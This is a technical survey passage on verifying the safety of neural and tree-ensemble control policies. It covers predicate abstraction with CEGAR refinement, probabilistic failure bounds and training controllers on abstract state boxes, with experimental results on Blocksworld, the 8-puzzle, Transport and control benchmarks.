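Every predicate the loop added on these problems was a threshold of the form v ≥ c, so we can compare the final sets with the set of all possible thresholds. Vinzent and Hoffmann's workshop paper reports that the Blocksworld safety proofs used 10 to 16 percent of all thresholds for four blocks, 28 to 35 percent for six and 44 percent for eight. The hand-picked sets had worked fastest at 40 and 56 percent on the two larger tasks, so the loop ended up with similar or smaller sets even though nobody had specified which variables to leave until last. On the 8-puzzle, however, the proofs used 90 and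 93 percent, which is nearly enough to distinguish every value of every variable.

Most rounds dealt with ordinary spuriousness. The longest successful proof, for an 8-puzzle policy, took 72 rounds, and only 14 involved the policy's decisions. This makes sense because the loop starts with no predicates and first has to find the basic conditions of the problem. In Transport, by contrast, 20 of the 22 rounds for the 32-neuron policy involved the policy's decisions. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that the loop was repeatedly searching for the right start state, much as in the example of the cart that may start at 8.

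Without the search order, witness splitting failed on seven of the policies it had otherwise solved, and the time for the eight-block policy that turned out to be unsafe rose from 169 to 28,757 seconds. The scores did not help with Transport because its unsafe condition is a single yes-or-no variable, so they cannot show whether a state is getting closer to danger.

### Comparison with a general model checker

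Vinzent and colleagues also translated the networks into the input language of nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, and ran six of its algorithms. None proved any policy safe, though five can prove safety in principle.

For unsafe policies, nuXmv was much more competitive. It found a path to an unsafe state for all six, and for three of them its best algorithm was about ten to twenty times faster than witness splitting. On the other three, the Transport policies, witness splitting was 11 to 190 times faster. All the unsafe paths had at most four steps, which suits a search that tries short paths first. But even a short path can be hard to find with a large network. In 2022, bounded search could not finish checking a single step of the 64-neuron Transport policy in 12 hours, while the refinement loop found a one-step path to an unsafe state in 1.4 seconds.

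One of nuXmv's algorithms builds predicate abstractions explicitly and refines them with CEGAR, which makes it the most similar to the new method. It didn't finish on any of the 27 policies. Vinzent and colleagues conclude that refinement techniques not designed for neural networks are unsuitable for such policies. That seems right for the tools they tested, but their method has a different refinement rule and a solver specialized for networks, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from witness splitting.

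### Policies that were safe because they stopped

These experiments still ended a run when the policy picked an unavailable action. A policy that always chose to go back at position 0 would therefore count as safe from there, although the cart would never move.

In 2024, Vinzent and Hoffmann verified the same policies when restricted to available actions, a restriction called applicability filtering. The filter complicates the transition test, which otherwise checks only that the output for the chosen action a is higher than every other output. With the filter, each other action b must either have a lower output or be unavailable, and b is unavailable only if each of its operators has a guard condition that fails.

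The obvious encoding lists every combination of failed conditions. If b has ten operators with three conditions each, there are 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. Vinzent and Hoffmann instead wrote one constraint per operator, which holds if b's output is lower or if one of the operator's three conditions fails. Together, the ten constraints are equivalent to the long list. With this encoding and several other simplifications, the time for one four-block policy fell from 41,459 seconds to 40.

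The filtered results make it possible to look again at the 14 policies that witness splitting had proved safe:

| Result with the filter | Number of policies |
|---|---|
| Still safe | 8 |
| Unsafe | 2 |
| No answer within the limits | 4 |

The two policies that became unsafe are the 32-neuron 8-puzzle policy already mentioned and its 64-neuron counterpart, which also ignores costs. The 2023 experiments had proved the 64-neuron policy safe, but Vinzent and Hoffmann could not point out that its result had changed, because their new run without the filter exceeded its limits. They also ended each run when it reached the goal, which did not affect the safety results.

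With the filter, all six 8-puzzle policies are unsafe, and *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* reports that they never reach the goal. So the two proofs with the most predicates, which took more than eleven hours each, depended on policies getting stuck. The loop could not have revealed this, because it took as given the rule that a run ends after an unavailable action. The filter overturned none of the Blocksworld proofs, though four remained undecided.

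### Choosing predicates by relevance

Witness splitting adds a bound for every variable on which the witness and the state reached in the replay differ, even if the variable does not affect the policy's decision. Suppose a policy depends only on x, the witness has x = 8 and y = 3, and the replay reached x = 7 and y = 9. Witness splitting adds x < 8 and y > 3. The bound on y divides groups of states without separating any of the policy's decisions.

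Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, tried to leave out such bounds. They adapted VeriX, a method that explains a network's output by finding the input features it depends on. Their version starts from the witness, lets some variables move up to a fraction ε of the way towards their values in the replayed state, and holds the others fixed. If no such movement can change the policy's action, the moving variables are irrelevant for that ε.

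The method tests the variables one at a time, starting with those that seem to affect the network's outputs least. Marabou checks whether each one can join the irrelevant set. A binary search repeats the procedure to find the smallest ε, within a tolerance of 0.05, for which at least one variable is relevant. Only the relevant variables then get new bounds. The extra Marabou queries take little time compared with building the abstraction.

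Vinzent and colleagues also varied the position of the bound. Suppose the policy picks the required action when x is at least 18, the witness has x = 20 and the replayed state has x = 10. Placing the bound at the witness gives x ≥ 20, and placing it halfway between the states gives x ≥ 15. The action can first change at x = 17, which is 0.3 of the way from the witness to the replayed state, so using ε gives x ≥ 17, the closest of the three to the true boundary in this example.

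They compared seven variants on 18 of the Blocksworld and 8-puzzle policies, with ten random seeds for each combination. One variant chose both the variables and the positions of the bounds at random. On the 16 policies that at least one variant solved, the fastest was:

- a relevance-based variant for 7 policies
- a variant that used all differing variables for 5
- a variant that used only the most sensitive variable for 3
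- the random variant for 1

The differences could be large in either direction. For one six-block policy, the best relevance-based variant cut the average time from about 32,000 seconds to 4,100. For a four-block policy, using relevant variables while keeping the bound at the witness raised the average time from about 1,400 seconds to 10,000. But on 9 of the 16 policies, all seven variants, including the random one, had average times of the same order of magnitude as the fastest. Placing the bound at the witness, the simplest choice, worked best overall.

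Vinzent and colleagues call the results "highly inconclusive". They suggest the benchmarks are too small to show the benefit of choosing variables well, and cite the performance of the random variant as a sign of this. They also found times varied a lot between seeds, presumably because the witnesses and replayed states are whatever the solvers happen to return. For each variant, the standard deviation was the same order of magnitude as the average time on at least half the 16 policies.

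The predicate counts suggest another reason: if a proof needs a certain set of thresholds, it may not matter much which rule adds them. For the smallest eight-block network, selecting by relevance reduced the average number of predicates added because of the policy's decisions from 27 to 11. But the loop added more predicates for ordinary spuriousness, so the total stayed at 62. The number of rounds rose from 36 to 52. Totals were also similar on most of the other policies. There might still be a difference on larger benchmarks whose state spaces have many variables that the proof never needs.

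Because results vary between seeds, a case listed as "open" in the earlier results may be settled with a different seed. The 32-neuron eight-block policy that ignores costs was one of the seven open cases in the first 2023 experiments, but some later runs with different seeds proved it safe within the same 12-hour limit.

### A boundary that thresholds fit badly

These variants change where the thresholds go, but they all use thresholds on single variables. The researchers chose this form because it is simple for the solver. A neural network's decisions often depend on combinations of variables, so the real boundary between decisions can run diagonally.

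Suppose x and y are integers from 0 to 9, and a policy brakes exactly when x + y ≥ 10. The predicate x + y ≥ 10 divides the 100 states into two groups that match the policy's decisions. Single-variable predicates need all 18 possible thresholds to reproduce the same boundary. For example, the policy brakes at (4, 6) but not at (4, 5), so a threshold must separate y = 5 from y = 6, and the same reasoning applies to every other pair of neighbouring values of x or y. These thresholds divide the states into 100 groups of one state each.

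A proof may not need the whole boundary. If the system only reaches states near one part of it, a few thresholds may be enough, and the Blocksworld results show that this can happen. The experiments provide less evidence about problems where a few thresholds aren't enough. Leaving out Racetrack in 2023 was reasonable, but it removed the known case where thresholds had worked worst.

The policy's decision could itself be a predicate, such as "the policy goes forward here", which would describe the boundary exactly. Vinzent and Hoffmann considered this in the workshop paper and rejected it because each such predicate adds another copy of the network to the transition test. They left other kinds of linear predicates, which could include x + y ≥ 10, for later work.

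So the loop automates only part of the choice. It determines which thresholds to add and when to stop, but people decided that the policy's behaviour must be described by thresholds. The termination theorem still holds for this restricted language, because enough thresholds can separate all the states. But separating them all amounts to enumeration, which abstraction was supposed to avoid.

### Policies made of thresholds

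Another option is to change the policy so that its decisions fit the predicates better. A decision tree consists of yes-or-no tests that each compare one variable with a number, and each path ends at a score. A tree ensemble adds up the scores of several trees. A tree-ensemble policy has one ensemble for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* keeps the refinement loop and replaces Marabou with Veritas, a solver for tree ensembles. Veritas accepts only constraints that limit each variable to a range, but a transition test may also need a constraint between variables, such as y − x = 3. The researchers handle such constraints by adding trees that penalize an action in any state that violates the constraint. The penalty is as large as the greatest possible difference between two actions' scores, so the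 penalized action cannot score highest. Any state Veritas finds in which the action does score highest must therefore satisfy the constraint.

The trees were trained to imitate neural policies. On most problems, they chose the same action as the neural policies in nearly every state and reached the goal about as often. But good trees were sometimes hard to learn for Beluga, a logistics problem based on an application at Airbus. The verifier was faster on the trees in almost every case, often by orders of magnitude. It proved some trees safe within seconds when it could not finish verifying the corresponding neural policies in 12 hours.

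This is partly due to the specialized solver, Veritas. Replacing it with a general-purpose solver made verification at least ten times slower on all but the smallest problems. The predicates may also fit trees better, since a tree ensemble's decision boundary consists entirely of single-variable thresholds, but the experiments didn't test this.

A proof about a tree does not carry over to the network it imitates, so anyone who wants to rely on the proof has to deploy the tree. The paper also tests policies for a Turtlebot, a small robot that has to avoid obstacles. One of the neural networks was unsafe because it could drive into a wall, but the trees trained to imitate it turned instead and were safe. The paper describes this as a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded the trees for behaving differently from the network.

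The Turtlebot experiments were also the first to use the method with real-valued variables. The researchers made the problem larger by increasing the robot's initial distance from the nearest obstacle. For the safe neural policy, the verification time stayed about constant because the loop found the same small reason for safety at every distance. A person choosing predicates by hand might have divided up the whole distance.

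In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (2026), Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues tried networks whose hidden neurons are logical rules. Each of these neurons combines yes-or-no inputs with "and" or "or", and the final layer adds up weighted scores for the actions. They trained these networks to imitate 26 neural policies by copying either the chosen action or the scores of all actions, then tried to verify the original policies and the imitations with the same refinement loop. Within 24 hours, the verifier reached a verdict on 5 of the neural policies, 12 of the networks that copied actions and 16 of those that copied scores.

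Most of the additional verdicts were "unsafe". Four of the neural policies were safe, and so were four of the networks that copied scores. Those networks also tended to be worse at their tasks. Still, a quick "unsafe" verdict is useful to someone who can train another policy. It may well have been the right answer for most of the neural policies too, since Putrich and colleagues found unsafe runs by simulation for 18 of the 21 that the verifier could not settle.

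They also compared using a separate yes-or-no input for every possible value of every variable with using the conditions people had already written into the environment model and the task, such as y ≤ 5 or x = y + 1. With these conditions, the average rule shrank from 47 inputs to 6 in the networks that copied actions, and from 65 to 8 in those that copied scores. The number of unsettled cases fell from 19 to 14 and from 21 to 10, respectively. A condition like x = y + 1 relates two variables directly, which no single threshold can do.

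## Safety bounds when chance is involved

In many real systems, as in Racetrack when moves can fail, no policy can make an accident impossible, so verification instead bounds how likely one is. The safety property to prove is then that the closed loop reaches an unsafe state with probability at most some number p.

Suppose the cart on the track sometimes slips. When it moves forward from position 4, it lands on 8 instead of 6 with probability 0.01, and its next move takes it to 10 or beyond. A cart that starts at 0 reaches position 4 after two moves and, if it doesn't slip, returns there every three moves. It can reach the unsafe region on its fourth, seventh or tenth move, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.0099 and about 0.0098. The probability that it reaches the unsafe region within ten moves is about 0.0297.

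Refuting the claim that this probability is at most 0.02 requires all three paths, because the two most likely ones add up to only 0.0199. In *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, Han, Katoen and Damman (2009) therefore define a counterexample to the claim "at most p" as a set of paths to an unsafe state whose probabilities add up to more than p. They proved that a finite set is always enough to refute such a claim. However, for a protocol in which computers in a ring elect a leader, the size of the set can grow doubly exponentially with the protocol's parameters.

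The time limit also matters. The cart keeps returning to position 4, so without a limit it eventually slips with probability 1.

### Controllers with random faults

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied deterministic policies whose actions may not execute as intended. In their experiments, every action is "sticky", meaning it runs twice with probability 0.2, and nothing else in the environment model is random.

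Their abstraction is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each state offers one or more choices and each choice leads to next states with fixed probabilities. Each abstract state is a box of real states. The method cuts each box into smaller ones in which the network picks a single action. The real state could be in any of these smaller boxes, so the MDP represents the possibilities as choices without probabilities. The fault, by contrast, has a probability of 0.2. Assuming the worst choice at every step gives an upper bound on the probability of failure from every state in the starting box.

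To find the smaller boxes for an action, the method adds a layer to the network whose output is negative if the network picks that action and positive if it doesn't. It then computes a lower and an upper bound on this output over the box. If both bounds are negative, the network always picks the action in that box, and if both are positive, it never does. Otherwise the method halves the box along its longest side and repeats the check on each half. It can also split starting boxes whose failure bound is too high and recompute the bound for each part.

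Bacci and Parker tested this on a pendulum and a cart-pole, over seven time steps. Fifty rounds of splitting increased the pendulum's abstraction from about 160,000 states to 225,000 and uncovered more starting regions with a failure bound of zero. Building and solving the abstractions took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart-pole.

### Policies that choose at random

Some policies choose actions at random, for example to be harder for an opponent to predict. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) extended the approach to these policies and allowed template polyhedra, whose faces have fixed directions, as well as boxes.

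The network gives each action a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. These probabilities vary between the concrete states in a group, so an interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. To solve it, the verifier assumes the worst probabilities that fall within these ranges and add up to 1.

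Softmax isn't linear, so a mixed-integer linear program cannot bound the action probabilities directly, but it can find the lowest and highest score of each action within a polyhedron. Combining an action's highest score with the lowest scores of all the others gives an upper bound on its probability, and the opposite combination gives a lower bound.

If the score for braking ranges from 1 to 2 across a group of states and the score for accelerating ranges from 0 to 1, the upper bound on the probability of accelerating is e¹/(e¹ + e¹) = 0.5. The lower bound is e⁰/(e⁰ + e²), or about 0.12. If accelerating leads to a crash with probability 0.2 and braking never does, the upper bound on the probability of a crash is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

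This bound may be too high. If the two scores rise and fall together, so that braking always scores 1 more than accelerating, the policy accelerates with probability 0.27 in every state of the group and the crash probability is about 0.05. The method bounds each score separately, so it loses the relation between them, just as a box loses the relation between two variables.

Splitting the group makes the bound tighter. The user sets a limit on the spread, the largest gap between an action's upper and lower probability, and the method keeps splitting any group whose spread exceeds it. The spread in the example is 0.38, so the method would split the group under the limit of 0.33 that Bacci and Parker used for cruise control. If it cuts the group where the scores reach 1.5 and 0.5, the spread in each half is about 0.2 and the crash bound falls to 0.076.

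To decide where to cut, the method samples 1,000 states from the polyhedron and runs the network on them. For each direction in the template, it looks for the cut that best separates states where an action is likely from states where it is unlikely, then uses the direction with the best result. The samples only guide the cuts. The final probability ranges come from the exact optimization, so an unlucky sample can't make the bound unsound.

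This procedure splits groups where the policy's behaviour varies, even if the variation is unrelated to safety, whereas CEGAR reacts to a failed proof.

### Why these bounds stop after a few steps

The method builds its model forwards from the start states, one time step at a time, and usually produces new polyhedra at each step. It stops after k steps, so the bound covers only those steps. With a three-hour limit, Bacci and Parker could usually go no further than 20 steps for the bouncing ball, 7 for cruise control and 6 for an inverted pendulum.

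Faster computers would help only partly, because errors in the probabilities add up too. If the abstraction adds a false crash risk of 1 percent at every step, the bound on crash risk is at least 63 percent after 100 steps, even for a perfectly safe policy.

One way to save time is to reuse an earlier polyhedron whenever a new one lies entirely inside it. This makes the model smaller, but it replaces the new set with a larger one. The table shows the upper bound on the probability of failure with and without reuse, followed by the running time in minutes.

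| Problem | Shape | With reuse | Without reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, wide range of starts | Box | 0.63 (30) | 0.006 (91) |
| Bouncing ball, wide range of starts | Octagon | 0 (33) | 0 (111) |
| Cruise control, spread up to 0.33 | Box | 0.084 (85) | 0.040 (176) |
| Cruise control, spread up to 0.33 | Octagon | 0.078 (60) | 0.031 (152) |
| Cruise control, spread up to 0.33 | Custom | 0.47 (70) | 0.038 (113) |
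| Cruise control, spread up to 0.5 | Box | 0.62 (29) | 0.17 (64) |
| Cruise control, spread up to 0.5 | Octagon | 0.12 (30) | 0.12 (52) |
| Cruise control, spread up to 0.5 | Custom | 0.53 (34) | 0.16 (48) |
| Inverted pendulum | Box | 0.057 (71) | 0.057 (69) |

Verification with octagons proves that the bouncing ball policy never fails within 20 steps, yet boxes with reuse gave an upper bound of 0.63 on its probability of failure. For cruise control, the upper bounds range from 0.031 to 0.62. All are valid, so the lowest is the most informative, and the others are higher because of the choice of abstraction.

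The custom templates did worse than octagons here, unlike in the 2021 proofs, where the custom template left out the cars' absolute positions. The 2022 method can't leave them out because it needs a bound on every variable to split polyhedra. Bacci and Parker instead chose directions that fit the policy's decision boundaries. They suspect that these templates grouped together large areas that eventually overlapped the unsafe region.

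The method gives no lower bound on the probability of failure, so someone who saw only the figure of 0.62 could not tell whether the policy was dangerous or the abstraction was too coarse.

### Removing the time limit

The 2026 extension of policy predicate abstraction (PPA) by Vinzent and colleagues gives both lower and upper bounds, with no time limit. The planning problems have finitely many states, which the predicates divide into a fixed set of groups. Standard algorithms can compute the probability of ever reaching an unsafe group, even when paths loop back to earlier groups.

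Each operator in the environment model now has one or more possible updates, each with a probability. An abstract transition can therefore lead to several groups of states at once, and the solver must find a single concrete state whose possible successors match all of them. If several operators share the action the policy picks, the analysis assumes the worst one. Building the abstraction took only slightly longer than without probabilities, presumably because each operator has few possible outcomes.

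Refining it is much harder. Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, in *Probabilistic CEGAR*, had already developed a refinement loop for probabilistic systems without a neural policy. It could work very well. In a model of a wireless network protocol, raising the limit on one counter from 5 to 6 increased the full model from 5.2 million to 12.6 million states, while the abstraction stayed at about 34,000. But their method has to rule out two kinds of false alarm, and a neural policy doubles the number to four:

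| What is spurious | Because of the transitions | Because of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| A single path | The system cannot make these moves | The policy picks a different action on the way |
| A set of paths | No single start state allows enough of the paths | From every start state, the policy follows too few of them |

False alarms from single paths also occur without probabilities, and the new method removes them as before, with weakest preconditions and witness splitting. False alarms from sets of paths occur only with probabilities. Suppose a robot carries a load of 1 or 2 kilograms, and a coin toss sends it into the left or the right corridor. It crashes in the left corridor if the load is 1 kilogram and in the right one if it is 2, so the probability of a crash is 0.5 for either load. An abstraction that ignores the load combines the two crashes, although they can't happen with the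 same load, and gives a probability of 1.

The policy can cause the same problem. For example, the robot might be able to crash in either corridor with either load, but the policy steers it into danger only on the left when it carries 1 kilogram and only on the right when it carries 2 kilograms. The transitions then allow both crashes from one start state, and only the policy's decisions rule this out.

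### Checking a set of paths

The algorithm begins with the adversary, meaning the choice of transitions that makes an unsafe state most likely in the abstraction. If the resulting probability is at most p, the policy is safe with respect to p. Otherwise the algorithm has to find out whether the excess is real:

1. It collects abstract paths to an unsafe state, starting with the most probable, until their total exceeds p. It checks each one against the transitions, ignoring the policy.
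2. It finds the start state from which the system could follow the most probable combination of these paths, still ignoring the policy. If this combination is too improbable, the algorithm adds more paths. The alarm is spurious if even all the probability not yet collected could not raise the total above p.
3. It brings in the network and checks whether the policy can follow each path in the best combination.
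4. It checks whether the policy can follow all of them from one common start state. If so, the policy is unsafe with respect to p.

When the paths in a set need different start states, the algorithm separates those states. For each path, it picks a start state from which the path is possible. Then it lists the values of each variable in these states and adds a threshold at every value except the highest. For the robot, the loads are 1 and 2, so the new predicate is "load ≤ 1". The load doesn't change as the robot moves, so this predicate also splits the groups for the two corridors, and the bound falls from 1 to 0.5.

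Step 4 can miss a real danger because it tests only one combination of paths, and a different combination might also exceed p. Vinzent and colleagues accept this to avoid a harder query involving the network. They proved that the loop still ends with a correct answer, using the same argument as for the loop without probabilities.

A user doesn't have to choose p in advance. The algorithm can try values in steps of 0.05 and keep the predicates it has found. The abstraction gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, and the confirmed paths give a lower bound. The algorithm stops when the two bounds are at most 0.05 apart.

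### Which policies got useful bounds

Vinzent and colleagues changed the planning problems so that random events could make a policy unsafe. In Blocksworld, blocks can drop onto the table, which must not hold more than a fixed number. In the 8-puzzle, a tile can slip into a forbidden position. In Transport, a truck with more than one package can drop one. The time and memory limits were the same as in 2023.

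The algorithm finished on 16 of the 32 instances. The table gives some examples, where "filter" means the policy could choose only among available actions.

| Instance | Bounds on the probability of failure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, 64 neurons, ignoring costs | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 s |
| 4 blocks, 32 neurons, with costs | 0.27 to 0.28 | 1,145 s |
| 6 blocks, 32 neurons, ignoring costs | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 s |
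| 8 blocks, 32 neurons, ignoring costs | 0.95 to 1 | 31,376 s |
| 4 blocks, 16 neurons, with costs, filter | 0.34 to 0.42 | Unfinished |
| Transport, all four instances | 0.1 to 1 | Unfinished |

Of the 16 finished instances, 10 have a lower bound of at least 0.95. These results are conclusive, but they only show that the policy almost certainly fails. The other six have narrow bounds between 0.17 and 0.41, which a user could not easily have guessed. Among the unfinished instances, 10 stayed at 0.1 to 1, so the user learns only that the risk is at least 10 percent.

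Every policy in the experiment fails with a probability of at least 0.1, so the results don't show how the method would perform on a policy that fails once in a million runs, which is closer to what a safety-critical application would need. Steps of 0.05 would be far too coarse for a probability that small.

The unfinished runs had different bottlenecks. On six instances, five of them unfinished, the algorithm spent more than half its time analyzing counterexamples, and usually almost all of it. This was often due to the number of paths, which exceeded 10,000 on eight instances. The filter made this worse because it tends to produce many low-probability paths, and 9 of the 13 instances with a filter did not finish. But on the 10 instances with bounds of 0.1 to 1, counterexample analysis took at most 21 percent of the time, and usually almost none, while building and searching the abstraction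 took most of it.

Testing several values of p can be faster than testing only the one the user cares about. For a four-block policy with a filter, the algorithm could not prove a bound of 0.5 directly within the limits, but it proved that bound in 2,056 seconds when it worked through other values first.

Vinzent and colleagues also translated the policies for five existing probabilistic model checkers. Only Storm solved any of the instances, and it solved just one, a six-block policy with 16 neurons per layer. Storm took 180 seconds, while the new method took less than 80. Storm doesn't support real-valued variables, so its result is for a rounded version of the network.

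### Treating chance as the worst case

The earlier PPA experiments also involved random failures, but the verifier did not use their probabilities. It treated each outcome only as possible, which is called non-determinism, and so checked the policy against the worst case.

Worst-case analysis is sound, and a successful proof is stronger than any probability bound above zero. The Blocksworld proofs from 2023 show that no sequence of failed moves leads to an unsafe state. But a single unsafe path, however improbable, makes the verdict "unsafe". The cart would get that verdict even if it slipped only once in a billion moves, and the four-block policy that fails with a probability below 0.19 would get the same verdict as the eight-block policies that almost always fail.

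Adding predicates can't change this verdict, because the unlucky path exists in the worst-case model itself. A modeler who leaves out the probabilities has made some acceptable policies unprovable before refinement begins.

Including probabilities adds an assumption, though, because someone has to supply the numbers. In Bacci and Parker's fault model, an action sticks with probability 0.2 at each step, independently of earlier steps, so the probability of two faults in a row is 0.04. If a real motor that has stuck once is likely to stick again, the probability of two in a row could be close to 0.2, and the computed bound on failure may be too low.

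Ranges of probabilities can account for some of this uncertainty. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes how to build an interval MDP from sampled runs of a system, with probabilistic guarantees. It also describes a more conservative construction that over-approximates the reachable states and may include transitions that never occurred in the data. A worst-case proof needs no probabilities, only a model that lists every outcome that can occur.

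## Fixing the abstraction before training the controller

Most methods so far start with a trained controller and look for an abstraction that fits it. In *Learning on Abstract Domains*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead divided the state space into boxes first, then trained a network that receives the box rather than the exact state. All states in a box therefore get the same action.

One of their test problems is the mountain car, which must roll up the opposite slope to gain momentum before it can climb a hill. Its state is a position p and a velocity v. Suppose the boxes are 0.2 wide in position and 0.02 in velocity. A car with p = 0.19 and v = 0.01 is in the box [0, 0.2] × [0, 0.02], so the network receives the four numbers 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.02. It outputs an action, which then moves the car from its exact state. The network needs twice as many inputs as usual, but standard algorithms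 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) work almost unchanged.

Bak and Tran proved safety only for a rounded version of aircraft networks trained on exact states. Here the rounding is part of the controller from the start, so the proof covers the controller that people would use.

### One transition in numbers

In 2022, Jin, Tian and colleagues, in *Trainify*, worked through a transition from this box. Suppose the network's action for the box is 0.001, a slight push to the right. One step then changes the state as follows, where the cosine term is the effect of gravity on the slope:

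- p′ = p + v
- v′ = v + 0.001 − 0.0025 · cos(3p)

The verifier needs the smallest and largest values of p′ and v′ over the whole box. The new position lies between 0 and 0.22. The cosine falls from 1 at p = 0 to about 0.825 at p = 0.2, so the new velocity lies between −0.0015 and 0.0189. (The paper prints −0.0035 to 0.0165, which doesn't match its own equations and would leave out some states the car can reach.)

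This range crosses the grid lines at p = 0.2 and v = 0, so it overlaps four boxes. The abstraction gets a transition to each of them, including one back to the original box. Repeating this for every box the search reaches produces a finite graph, which an ordinary model checker can analyze.

The graph over-approximates the car's motion because it doesn't record where in a box the car is. The real car can move at most 0.02 per step in this box, so it needs at least ten steps to cover 0.2. In the graph, one step can take it from anywhere in the box to the next one. The graph also allows the car to stay in this box forever, but the real car's velocity falls by at least 0.00106 per step there, so it has to leave within 19 steps.

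### Why network size hardly matters

As with Bak and Tran's grid, the verifier runs the network once per box and treats the resulting action as a constant. The network can therefore be any size and use any type of neuron.

The dynamics still require care. Trainify, the tool Jin and colleagues built, finds their smallest and largest values with SciPy, a general library for numerical computing. Numerical optimizers can stop at a value that is only the best in its neighbourhood, which makes the computed range too small, and the verifier may then miss a danger.

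### Refining the boxes and retraining

The 2021 method used one box size throughout. Trainify starts with large boxes and puts training inside a CEGAR loop:

1. It trains the network on the current boxes.
2. It builds the graph and checks all the properties.
3. If a property fails, it halves the boxes where the failure occurs and resumes training on the finer grid.

To limit the number of new boxes, Trainify halves only the ranges of variables that the property mentions. For the property that the car eventually reaches the hilltop, it would split [0, 0.2] × [0, 0.02] into two boxes, with positions 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and leave the velocity range unchanged.

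This rule can pick the wrong variable. If the action stays at 0.001, halving the boxes along the position axis never removes the paths in the graph that keep the car in this region forever. No matter how narrow a box is in position, the computed range of next states overlaps the box itself, so the graph keeps a transition back to it. Halving along the velocity axis five times, which makes 32 boxes, removes these paths because each step then takes the car to a box with lower velocities.

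Unlike ordinary CEGAR, Trainify doesn't check whether a counterexample is real, because Jin and colleagues found it difficult to identify the start state behind a failing box. It therefore responds to false alarms and real controller faults in the same way, with smaller boxes and more training. When the failure disappears, the reason may be a more precise graph or a better controller.

The loop also cannot prove that a controller is unsafe, and it may never end. Vinzent and colleagues could prove that their loop ends because their systems have finitely many states and the policy stays fixed. In Trainify, the boxes can keep getting smaller and the policy changes in every round. Retraining can also change actions in boxes that caused no trouble, since all boxes share one network.

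### What Trainify proved

Jin and colleagues tested six control problems with nine properties, written in a logic for claims about all possible paths. Some properties go beyond safety, such as the claim that the mountain car will eventually reach the hilltop on every path. Checking the graph can prove such claims because the graph contains every real path, so whatever holds on all its paths also holds for the real car.

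They compared Trainify with Verisig 2.0, which encloses the behaviour of an ordinary network. The table shows some of the verification times, in seconds. Trainify's times are averages per round of the loop and exclude training. B1 and B2 are small nonlinear systems with two variables, and Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm.

| Claim | Hidden layers | Trainify | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
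| Mountain car reaches the hilltop | 2 × 16 | 26.8 | 45.5 |
| Mountain car reaches the hilltop | 2 × 200 | 29.1 | 3,709 |
| Pendulum stays within 90 degrees | 3 × 128 | 1.2 | Not supported |
| Cart-pole stays balanced for n steps | 3 × 64 | 3,266 | Not supported |
| B1 reaches its target | 2 × 20 | 89 | 4.6 |
| B2 reaches its target | 2 × 20 | 1.2 | No proof |
| Tora stays in range for n steps | 3 × 100 | 1,132 | 1,271 |
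| Tora stays in range for n steps | 3 × 200 | 1,242 | 6,829 |

Making the mountain car's network much larger barely affected Trainify, while Verisig's time rose about eightyfold. On B1, however, Verisig was much faster.

Trainify proved all 16 combinations of network and property, and Verisig proved 8. These counts somewhat overstate the difference, because Trainify could keep changing its controllers until they passed, while Verisig was applied to ordinary controllers as they were. Some of those were faulty, as simulation showed when the ordinary B2 controllers violated the target-reaching property 27 and 23 times.

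Trainify's controllers earned about as much reward as ordinary ones. In ten comparisons, they were slightly ahead in four, equal in four and behind in two. Both losses were on B2, where Trainify's controllers averaged −29 and −27, compared with −26 and −24 for the ordinary ones, even though the ordinary controllers sometimes missed the target on that problem.

Training on boxes also made the controllers less sensitive to moderate noise, since a slightly wrong reading often falls in the same box and leads to the same action.

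### What coarse boxes cost

A coarse abstraction can prevent a proof whether it is fixed before or after the controller is trained, but it can affect how well the controller works only if it is fixed before.

Suppose the cart on the track earns more reward the further forward it is. A policy that receives the exact position can go forward at positions up to 7 and back from 8 onwards. The cart then cycles safely through 7, 9 and 8. Now divide the track into two boxes, 0–5 and 6–11. Going forward is safe at 7 but not at 8, so the policy has to go back everywhere in the second box. The best the cart can do is cycle through 5, 7 and 6. A more precise proof can't recover the lost reward, because the controller gets the same input at 7 and 8.

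In their 2021 experiments, Jin and colleagues tried three box sizes. The pendulum controllers performed about equally well with all three, while the mountain car and cart-pole controllers did better with smaller boxes.

They also examined how box size affected proofs for the cart-pole. The safety property limited the pole's angle to π/15 radians (about 0.209), and a relaxed version allowed 0.22. The box sizes below are listed in the order of cart position, cart velocity, pole angle and pole angular velocity.

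| Box size | Limit π/15 | Limit 0.22 | Boxes visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 | No proof | No proof | 450,000 |
| 0.001, 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 | No proof | Proof | 510,000 |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.01 | No proof | Proof | 350,000 |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | Unfinished | Unfinished | 1,000,000 |

The controller in the first row already earned close to as much reward as an ordinary one, so boxes small enough for good performance may still be too large for a proof. But each row has a different controller, and the failures may be real faults or false alarms. The last row is inconclusive because the search reached its limit without finding a violation, and the remaining boxes could contain one.

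### How the number of boxes grows

Dividing each of n variables into k intervals gives k^n boxes. For mountain car, *Learning on Abstract Domains* used boxes measuring 0.00001 in position by 0.000001 in velocity, and about 25 billion of them fill the full range of both variables. The search visited only 1.3 million boxes and took 19 minutes to prove that the car reaches its destination. However, the proof covers only cars that start at rest within a stretch 0.0001 wide, on a track 1.8 long. Allowing each new position to deviate by up to 0.0001 roughly tripled both the number of boxes visited and the search time.

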